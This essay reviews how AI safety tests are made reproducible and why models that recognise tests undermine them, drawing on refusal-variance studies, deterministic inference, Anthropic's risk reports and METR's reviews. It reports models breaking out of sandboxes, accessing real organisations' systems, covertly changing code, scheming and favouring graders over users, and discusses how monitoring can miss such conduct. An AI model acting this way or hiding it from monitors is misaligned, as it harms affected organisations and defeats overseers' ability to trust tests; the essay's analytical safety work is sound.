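Safety tests often send a model harmful requests and count how many it refuses. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of harmful requests in disguised text, repeated some of these tests with greedy decoding. Only 12% to 58% of the answers were identical, depending on the model and the test. The verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

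Most of these changes cancelled out. The study's main measure is the gap between a model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, and repeating the tests moved it by only 0.01 to 0.06. A developer could therefore publish a fairly reproducible refusal rate without being able to say reliably which requests the model refuses. Zhang and colleagues warn that the changes might not cancel under other conditions.

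At higher temperatures, numerical variation is only part of the problem. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request five times at each of four temperatures. Another language model classified each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

| Temperature | Requests with more than one verdict in five runs, by model | Agreement between one run and the majority of five, Llama 3.1 8B |
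|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5–12% | 98.7% |
| 0.3 | 10–18% | 95.1% |
| 0.7 | 11–20% | 92.8% |
| 1.0 | 13–24% | 90.3% |

In the first row, the tested models do not sample randomly, so their share of the changes comes from numerical variation. At higher temperatures they also draw tokens at random, which explains most of the increase. When Larsen combined all 20 runs of Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the majority verdict 92.5% of the time, so it would have labeled about one request in 13 differently from the majority.

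The judge's verdicts also vary. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to 154 of the requests, yet for nine of those requests the judge gave mixed verdicts. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, so random sampling probably contributed. Zhang and colleagues ran their judge at temperature zero, but when it judged unchanged answers again, some results still changed by up to 0.04. An assessor measuring how much a model varies therefore has to measure the judge's variation separately, for example by having it judge the same answer several times.

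The instability occurs mostly in requests where the line between acceptable and harmful is unclear. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests about copyrighted material fell below Larsen's threshold for stability, but none of the requests about self-harm did. Part of the instability also comes from verdicts that switch between refusal and partial compliance. If we count partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with changing verdicts across all 20 runs falls from 24.9% to 11.4%.

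Larsen calls the majority verdict the ground truth, which is reasonable for measuring what a model usually does but less so for assessing safety. If a model refuses a request 19 times and complies once, the majority verdict is "refuse" and the run in which it complied counts as a misclassification, even though that run may be the most important of the 20 to an assessor.

### How repetition brings out a rare answer

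If each run of a prompt independently has a probability *p* of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 3/*n* rule for failure-free operation comes from the same formula.

| Chance of a bad answer per run | 3 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
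| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

A test with three runs will nearly always miss an answer that comes up once in 1,000 runs, but if 10,000 people send the same prompt, at least one of them will almost certainly get it. One determined person can also send the prompt repeatedly. Larsen looked at the 454 combinations of model and request in which the model had complied at least once. For half of them, an attacker would need about two attempts or fewer on average.

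Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, compared the results of running each of about 90 prompts three times and 100 times. For all four models tested, fewer prompts had no failures after 100 runs than after three. Broadwater counts gibberish as well as harmful answers as failures, which makes a large difference to some models' failure rates. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, for example, failed in 7.8% of runs but gave harmful answers in only 1.3%.

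The formula assumes that runs are independent, which may not be true of these 100 because they were at temperature zero. Random sampling with a fresh seed for each run gives independent draws, but numerical variation depends on the server. If the load stays the same throughout a test, all 100 runs may follow the same path. They would then provide little more information than one run, and the answer might still change when the server became busier. Broadwater warns that correlations of this kind can make the estimates look more certain than they are.

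### Changes that better arithmetic cannot prevent

Even perfectly repeatable arithmetic gives the same answer only if the model and its input stay the same. People who use a model over the internet have to trust the provider that the model hasn't changed. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, points out that a company can change a remote model or add behaviour that users have no way to audit, but gives no documented case of a secret change. Even an announced update can make an earlier result impossible to repeat if the company no longer runs the old version.

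Changing inputs are the larger problem for agents. Suppose an agent books a train ticket and an assessor wants to repeat the run a week later. The cheap seats may have sold out, which would give the agent a good reason to act differently. The assessor could record every web page and reply the agent received during the first run, then play them back. But if the agent looks up a different train the second time, the recording contains no reply. Recordings therefore work best with a model that gives repeatable answers, because it will make the same requests again.

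Outside assessors have the least control over how a model is run, because they usually send their tests to the developer's servers, where they cannot choose the GPUs, the batch size or the other requests in the batch. If an answer changes at temperature zero, they cannot tell whether the developer has updated the model or other users' traffic has changed the rounding. Assessors who receive a copy of the model can run it on their own computers, but its answers may differ from those of the public service.

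Hatta proposes borrowing *reproducible builds* from open-source software. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the published source code and tools gets the same program, bit for bit. For an AI model, this would mean repeating the training and getting the same weights. That would prove that the model came from the stated data and code, but repeating the training of a large model costs far too much for most outsiders. Even if a rebuild succeeded, batching could still make two identical copies of the model give different answers on busy and quiet servers.

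### Paying for repeatable answers

The simplest remedy is to calculate more precisely, so that rounding rarely changes which token scores highest. On the 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of the DeepSeek model's answers differed somewhere across the 12 setups in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format. According to Yuan and colleagues, the 32-bit format doubles both memory use and running time. As a compromise, they propose storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which uses 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version. Fewer than 3.4% of answers differed with this method, though neither method guarantees identical answers.

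Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the GPU programs that add up numbers so that they do the additions for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. Engineers call these programs batch-invariant kernels, which are unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. With them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved version.

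Later software is more efficient, but making answers repeatable still slows it considerably. Gond and colleagues measured the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, and found that it processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. One request that needs a repeatable answer also slows down every other request in its batch. In their example, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the rate fell to 415.

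LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, avoids most of this cost by checking tokens after the model has written them:

1. The model writes a few dozen tokens in the usual fast way.
2. The server recalculates them all in a single pass of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order.
3. If the recalculated tokens match, the server releases them to the user.
4. If one differs, the server keeps the tokens before it, replaces it with the recalculated token, and resumes writing from there.

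Recalculating is fast because the model can process existing tokens in parallel but has to generate new ones one at a time. More than half of the requests never needed a correction. In the example with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, 2% below the ordinary rate. Gond and colleagues tested it on only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

The overhead is low only if the operator knows in advance which requests need repeatable answers. Assessors know this for their own tests, but nobody knows which ordinary conversations will lead to an accident. To be able to replay any incident exactly, a company would have to check every request, which would slow down the whole service. LLM-42 can check every request, and when it did, it was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads.

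### A proof that the answers repeat

Fixing the effect of batch size may not be enough to make outputs identical. A server can also change the order of the additions by reading a long prompt in pieces of varying size, or by reusing stored calculations from an earlier request that began with the same words. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, another popular program. With Google's small Gemma 3 model, every mode failed some comparisons in every category. One vLLM mode matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between different batches. The tests checked whether the model's raw scores for each token matched to the last bit, so many of these mismatches would not have changed a word of the answer.

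Vosti is an alternative with a proof that, on a fixed model and setup, two requests with the same prompt and seed get identical scores and tokens for as long as both are running. The first part of the proof covers the software that schedules requests and stores earlier calculations. Its central invariant is that every stored value equals the value a fresh calculation would give. This part needed about 65,000 lines of proof for 14,000 lines of code. The second part shows that the GPU programs apply the same operations to a request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. Vosti also passed all 5,488 comparisons in tests on seven models.

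The trusted base includes the GPU, the compiler for the GPU programs and the tool that translates those programs for the verifier. The proof also assumes that certain numbers stay finite during the calculation, which Vosti does not check while it runs. Vosti does not guarantee the same answer on different types of GPU. It runs on only one GPU at a time and does not support *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only some of their parts. The Qwen model in the Feynman experiment has this design and is too large for one GPU, so Vosti could not have run it. For the models it supports, Vosti generates answers 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes and both programs' ordinary modes.

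This is a success for the older methods of verification, possible because "the same answer again" can be specified exactly. But an answer can meet that specification without being good. Qin and colleagues note that an engine that always returned zeros would be perfectly deterministic.

### What an assessor can do with exact replay

Exact replay is most useful for auditing claims about tests. If a developer publishes a surprising conversation with the model, an outsider who has the same weights, software and seed can rerun it and confirm that the model produced it. Gond and colleagues list safety audits among the tasks that need exact replay. A successful replay does not show that the conversation is typical, because the developer may have tried 500 seeds and published the best result.

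Replay also helps with debugging. Suppose an agent deleted a customer's files after reading a certain email. An engineer can replay the run without the email, and if the agent no longer deletes the files, removing the email caused the change. Without exact replay, the agent might have behaved differently the second time even with the email, so the engineer would need many runs of each version to be sure. ByteDance's engineers relied on the same principle when they made training exactly repeatable to find defective chips.

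Investigators can reconstruct much of an incident without replaying it, because a complete log already records what the model read and wrote. They can also feed the recorded text back through the model and recover almost the same internal calculations, since rounding differences stay small as long as the tokens are fixed. This could show, for example, whether the model almost chose a different action. It requires the log and a copy of the exact model, so keeping both is probably a better first investment than a deterministic server.

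An assessor can't learn from any of these uses how the model would respond to a slightly different prompt, because even a safe answer that repeats perfectly covers only one wording. Replaying the original question to Phi-4 would never have revealed how much more dangerous some of Angell and colleagues' rewordings were.

Determinism can hide variation that matters. Thinking Machines Lab's fix reduced 80 different answers to one by always adding numbers in the same order. If one of the 80 had been dangerous, the deterministic version might have given a safe answer every time, while servers running ordinary software still occasionally gave the dangerous one. An assessor who tests in a deterministic mode therefore needs to know whether the public service uses it too.

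### Many runs or one repeatable run

Yuan and colleagues recommend that researchers with enough computing power use random sampling, run each test many times, and report the average with error bars. For those with less, they suggest a single greedy run in the 32-bit format. Their results support this order of preference. When the DeepSeek model was sampled 16 times in bfloat16 on the 30 competition problems, its average score had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points across setups. With 64 runs, this fell to 0.4 points, compared with about 9 for single greedy runs. Averaging removed most of the effect of the hardware, but it did not make individual answers repeatable.

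Repeated runs also show how often a model misbehaves, which matters more for safety. If ten of 1,000 independent runs produce a bad answer, the true rate is probably between about 0.5% and 1.8%. A single exactly repeatable run would either produce the bad answer or not, and repeating it would add no information. Outside assessors can also do repeated runs without the developer's help.

But the error bars apply only to the conditions of the test, not to other prompts or later versions of the model, and they are too narrow if the runs were not independent. Readers also have to trust that the 1,000 runs took place and that the assessor counted them correctly. The proofs in earlier cases did not require this trust because anyone could recheck them.

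For estimating how a model behaves, then, the case for repeated runs is stronger. An assessor who controls the server can have both repeated runs and exact replay, because a deterministic engine can do 1,000 sampled runs with 1,000 recorded seeds. The results give a rate with error bars, and a sceptic with access to the same model and setup can pick 20 of the runs and replay them exactly. Deterministic runs are slower, however. If each run takes 42 seconds of computing instead of 26, the same computing budget allows 38% fewer runs, which makes the error bars about 27% wider. That trade-off seems worthwhile when the assessor and the developer have reasons to distrust each other, but for a developer's routine internal tests the extra runs are probably more useful.

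## Tests on models that may know they are being tested

Repeated runs of a test show how often a model misbehaves in it, but not how the model behaves elsewhere if it can tell the test from ordinary use. Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* when a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. A model shows *strategic behaviour* if it changes how it acts based on how it expects people to observe or judge it.

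Neither was a concern with processors or game engines. But companies now use test results to argue that their most capable models are safe, and in August 2026 Anthropic published a long, detailed argument of this kind.

### Anthropic's argument as a safety case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers several dangers, including *misalignment*. Anthropic defines this, roughly, as reasoning that could influence what the model does and that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Honest mistakes do not count. The danger is that a model working inside an important organisation could use its access to tamper with systems or decisions there, for example by altering the results of safety research.

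Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of 15 July 2026. The claim covered Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, called Model 2, that Anthropic uses only internally. The argument divides the risk into three parts:

- harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about
- harm from unknown misalignment that appears in a wide range of situations, which Anthropic calls *pervasive*
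- harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations, which it calls *context-dependent*

Each part is the product of three factors: the probability that the misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Most of Anthropic's claims are reasons to think some of these factors are small.

| Claim | Main evidence | What it assumes |
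|---|---|---|
| The models probably lack strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to undermine oversight without leaving signs | They do badly in tests of hidden reasoning and concealment | They try their hardest in those tests |
| Known misalignment will do little catastrophic harm | In known incidents, the models seem to have been trying to complete their tasks | Anthropic has found the important incidents and understood them |
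| Unknown, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, experiments that deliberately produced misaligned models, and a set of tests called an alignment assessment | New models resemble earlier ones, and the assessment works on models that recognise it |
| Unknown, context-dependent misalignment will do little harm | Weaker evidence of the same kinds | The models could not carry out a complicated harmful plan |
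| Safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm | A model would need many attempts, and monitoring would catch at least one | The attempts leave traces where someone is looking |
| The analysis covers the important dangers | A list of eight routes to catastrophe | No serious danger is missing from the list |

The claim about covert capabilities supports most of the others. If a model cannot hide what it does, the absence of alarming incidents is good evidence that it is not dangerously misaligned, and monitors would probably notice if it were. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic expects many of its other claims to fail if this one is wrong. Because these claims can fail together, multiplying the three factors can understate the risk, as multiplying two judges' error rates does.

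Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose there is a 1% chance of severe misalignment, a 10% chance that it would lead the model to attempt something catastrophic, and a 20% chance that safeguards would fail to stop the attempt. The product is 0.02%. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the model has strong covert capabilities. If it does, we might put the chance of unnoticed misalignment at 20% and the chance that safeguards fail at 90%, while keeping the chance of an attempt at 10%. This possibility alone contributes 0.09%, more than four times the original figure.

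Anthropic seems to have allowed for doubts like this. Mowshowitz writes that its claims implied a very low risk, but it rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain. The rating in the previous report was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), another blogger's commentary.

### METR's verdict

In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic's argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

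Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The internal version included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Some public evidence also raises doubts about monitoring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 old transcripts. The fourth, from January, came to light only after Anthropic found transcripts in August that the scan had missed.

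Mowshowitz asks whether a company that needed a retrospective search to find such incidents would notice misalignment elsewhere. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is evidence that incidents this serious are rare, but not that Anthropic would notice the next one quickly.

### A reason that expires

Limited capability is a legitimate reason to trust a system. A two-year-old cannot open a childproof bottle, whatever the child intends. Similarly, a model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect even if it is badly misaligned. As with a certificate, the argument does not require good faith from the producer.

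However, children become more capable as they grow, and models improve much faster. In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) cited the model's weak reliability on highly complex tasks and weak ability to deceive. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 still listed limited reliability on complex tasks among the reasons the model could not undermine its own assessment. By August, the argument's first claim was the narrower one about covert capabilities.

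METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. At this pace, a safety case that relies on a model's weakness needs frequent renewal, and one that was sound in July may be out of date by the time outsiders have reviewed it.

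Tests can show that a model has an ability, but it is harder to show that a model lacks one, because a low score is only conclusive if the model tried. This makes the claim about covert capabilities circular, since a model that was good at concealment might also be good at hiding that skill. Even honest high scores can be uninformative. The commentary on the August report notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to measure the limits of their abilities.

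### When recognising a test changes the result

Evaluation awareness makes a test result misleading only if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. It may do so without planning to, because training may have given it one habit for situations that look like tests and another for everything else.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during it. Repeating the test would have given the same result. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but training could teach a language model to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it.

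Newer models notice tests more often. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says that its recent models can often tell when they are being tested. Inconsistent data or an unrealistic reply from a simulated tool can reveal the test. Developers can fix particular flaws like these, but a more capable model is likely to notice subtler ones.

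### What 3.1% and 96% mean together

Anthropic's newest results appear to show a large improvement. In November 2026, Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic rated Mythos 5.2's risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low.

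The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

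The 96% matters because a model that suspected a test that often could have a low recorded rate of misuse without improving on Mythos 5 at all when it thinks a situation is real. It would still use outside files or credentials in 39% of the scenarios it thought were real. If it never did so when it suspected a test, testers would record misuse in 39% of the 4% of scenarios it thought were real, or about 1.6% of all scenarios, which is lower than the 3.1% that Anthropic recorded. We would therefore expect the low figure from a much safer model, but also from one that had only become more suspicious.

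This calculation does not estimate how Mythos 5.2 really behaves. The two percentages come from different tests and different versions of the model, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it is not. The result for Opus 5.5 is also some evidence of a real improvement, because that model voiced suspicion less often and did almost as well, though a model may suspect a test without saying so.

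The problem also affects the 3/*n* rule. If a model passed all of 1,000 scenarios, the rule would put its failure rate below 0.3%. If it had suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 would count as evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the limit on its failure rate in such cases would be 7.5%.

Anthropic and AISI have already disagreed about how to interpret a similar improvement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI test that gave Mythos 5 internet access and a simulated network to attack. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about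 whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or evaluation awareness.

Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. In the four incidents Anthropic found in its own transcripts, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the internet. A model that believes this may attack a real company because it thinks the company is imaginary. Testers can therefore overestimate a danger as well as underestimate it.

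Failures in tests are still useful. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which leading models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts. These cases prove that the models can behave this way, at least in a simulation, and give developers something to fix. A clean result in the same simulations would be weaker evidence that a model is free of these behaviours, especially if the model recognised that it was in a simulation.

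### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning gives a model one possible reason to behave well in tests. A grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model can earn high scores by learning what its users want or by learning what its grader rewards. Performance on most tasks doesn't show which it has learned, because the grader usually rewards what users want.

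Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose preference it followed. In a simplified example, a model might learn that graders prefer short answers and users prefer long ones, and then receive an ordinary question. Versions from later in training sided more with the grader.

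The versions compared came from the same run, so the additional training probably caused the shift. But the experiment used one run of an older model, without the safety training that companies normally add, and the researchers had put the conflicting beliefs into the model. It shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to please its grader, but it doesn't measure how strongly models now on sale do so.

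A model like this need not have a harmful aim. It would behave well in a safety test because a test resembles grading, and the testers would learn little about how it behaves when it expects no grade. DeepSeek's prover exploited a flaw in one tactic, so fixing the tactic removed the problem. A general tendency to please graders would affect every test the model recognised as a test.

More varied training may not help. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues set out a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

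### What safety engineers find missing

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI companies' safety cases with those of older industries. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, and AI researchers often cite this history as a reason for adopting them. Feakins and colleagues argue that this history is a good reason only if the researchers also adopt the methods behind it.

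Their main complaint is that AI developers tend to build a model first and then call it safe because they could not find anything wrong with it. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it did not crash in testing. The complaint is even stronger for a model with evaluation awareness, since testers may find nothing wrong with a model that behaves well only in tests.

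They describe several standard methods that AI safety cases mostly leave out:

- Engineers identify *hazards*, the potential sources of harm, before building anything, and keep them in a log that assigns the work of dealing with each one.
- They eliminate a hazard if they can. Otherwise they make the harm less likely or less severe.
- They record the *residual risk*, meaning whatever is left, and a named owner decides whether to accept it.
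- In Britain, they must reduce each risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.
- They keep the safety case up to date until the system goes out of service.

Feakins and colleagues work through two hazards. One is a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In outline, the reasoning goes like this:

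1. The ability comes from the training data, which are too extensive for developers to remove every dangerous passage.
2. Developers use human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the method is imperfect.
3. They add training in which the model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers, a method called deliberative alignment.
4. The owner of the risk decides whether to accept what remains. This includes side effects, such as a model that flatters its users because people rated flattering answers highly.

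The other hazard they consider is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. Their diagram starts with the goal that the system causes no catastrophe, then requires separate evidence that developers controlled the hazard during development, at release and afterwards.

The example shows both the value and the limits of the older methods. Feakins and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Apollo Research used deliberative alignment to reduce the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. An engineer could record the remaining scheming in the hazard log as residual risk. But the researchers measured both rates in tests, so the drop may be partly due to the model recognising tests more often. The engineer could record this doubt in the log too, but that would not resolve it.

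Choosing the hazards is also difficult. Some AI safety cases count only catastrophes, which one proposal defines as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm, and who should decide. Mowshowitz also objects that showing Anthropic's eight routes to catastrophe are under control is weak evidence about dangers nobody anticipated, because the developers designed their safeguards with those eight in mind.

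### How developers can answer

Developers can reply that their arguments have already broadened. Anthropic's August report uses evidence about the training process as well as test results, and describes monitoring during training and internal use. It also lists its limitations, including the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

They can also say that engineers' methods depend on knowledge that nobody has about language models. An engineer can calculate how a turbine blade weakens with use, but no comparable theory predicts whether a certain kind of training will produce deception. Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods will probably transfer badly. They also say that one of the greatest difficulties is the lack of established standards from which developers could derive exact safety requirements.

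The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt goes further and argues that safety cases are the wrong goal. He says companies should focus on gathering and publishing evidence about risk, because having to argue for safety encourages poor reasoning. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is supposed to gather such evidence throughout development, and that engineers already use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely approve a decision already made.

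The critics seem to be right about timing. Mowshowitz lists several problems in Anthropic's development process that the company disclosed in the same report, including training that exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from graders. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes that reasoning less useful for detecting misalignment. An assessor who saw only the finished model's test results would not know to discount those results. A record of what training rewarded is valuable partly because the model cannot change it by behaving differently in a test.

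### Evidence from inside the network

Developers would depend less on behavioural tests if they could examine the model's reasoning directly. The usual method is to have another model read an AI agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. *Interpretability* research instead tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal calculations, so it could reveal something the model never wrote.

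Interpretability could help most with the ambiguity in the Mythos 5.2 results. Researchers would have to find the internal signal that corresponds to suspecting a test, suppress it, and repeat the sandbox scenarios. If misuse stayed near 3%, the improvement would probably be real. If it rose towards 39%, suspicion would be the better explanation for the low rate. They would also have to show that they had removed the suspicion without otherwise damaging the model, since a damaged model might misbehave for unrelated reasons.

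Using interpretability to certify that a model has no hidden aims would require much more. The tool would have to detect such aims in nearly every model that has them, and researchers can measure this only on models whose aims they already know. They can deliberately train misaligned models, as Anthropic has done, but those may be easier to detect than models that became misaligned by accident. Anthropic concluded from such experiments only that severe, pervasive misalignment was "somewhat unlikely". Developers would also have to avoid training models against the tool, because a model could then learn to pass the tool's checks, as it could with any other grader.

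### Training that carries over

Training might also provide assurance if it produces good behaviour everywhere, including in situations that nobody tested. Kutasov and colleagues report some success with older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Advising someone else is very different from facing the dilemma oneself, so the model had not simply memorised the test. It also helped to train on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why.

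They also trained the model directly on cases like those in the test. Its test scores improved, but its results in separate audits did not. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the training had worked.

Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that certain kinds of training generalize, while Lindsey was describing what often happens. But a developer who wants to rely on training needs evidence that it generalized in the particular model it is offering.

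Such evidence would have to come from situations unlike both the training and the developer's usual tests, preferably chosen by people who had no part in the training. The improvement would also have to survive further reinforcement learning, since later versions of o3 sided with their grader more than earlier ones did. But researchers measure how well training carries over by testing the model, so they would still need scenarios that the model does not recognise as tests, or a way to show that recognising them does not change its behaviour.

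### Assessors with inside access

Outside assessors can at least reduce the need to trust a company's account of its own evidence. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that METR ran early in 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with four outside groups that allow OpenAI to redact confidential information and request delays.

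This kind of access has already produced findings that test scores could not. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes three weeks of work by two researchers inside OpenAI. They found gaps in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents, and found that it was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the researchers began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. At Anthropic, staff discovered the transcripts that led to the fourth cybersecurity incident while collecting material for METR.

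Readers can treat an assessor's opinion as strong evidence only if they know that the company did not choose what the assessor saw. They also need enough of the evidence to judge the conclusion for themselves. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues for this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra writes that readers will have to trust assessors not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. METR's November assessment of Anthropic did not fully meet this standard, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

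Assessors with inside access can also get closer to the road test that exposed Volkswagen by reading records of the model's ordinary work for the company, where it has less reason to suspect a test. Mowshowitz, who doubts much of Anthropic's other evidence, considers a period of internal use valuable if the company monitors it properly. But ordinary work seldom gives a model the chance to do something catastrophic, and a model that knows about the monitoring may change its behavior. A bank examiner can also compare the accounts with exact legal requirements, whereas Cotra points out that assessors of AI have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.
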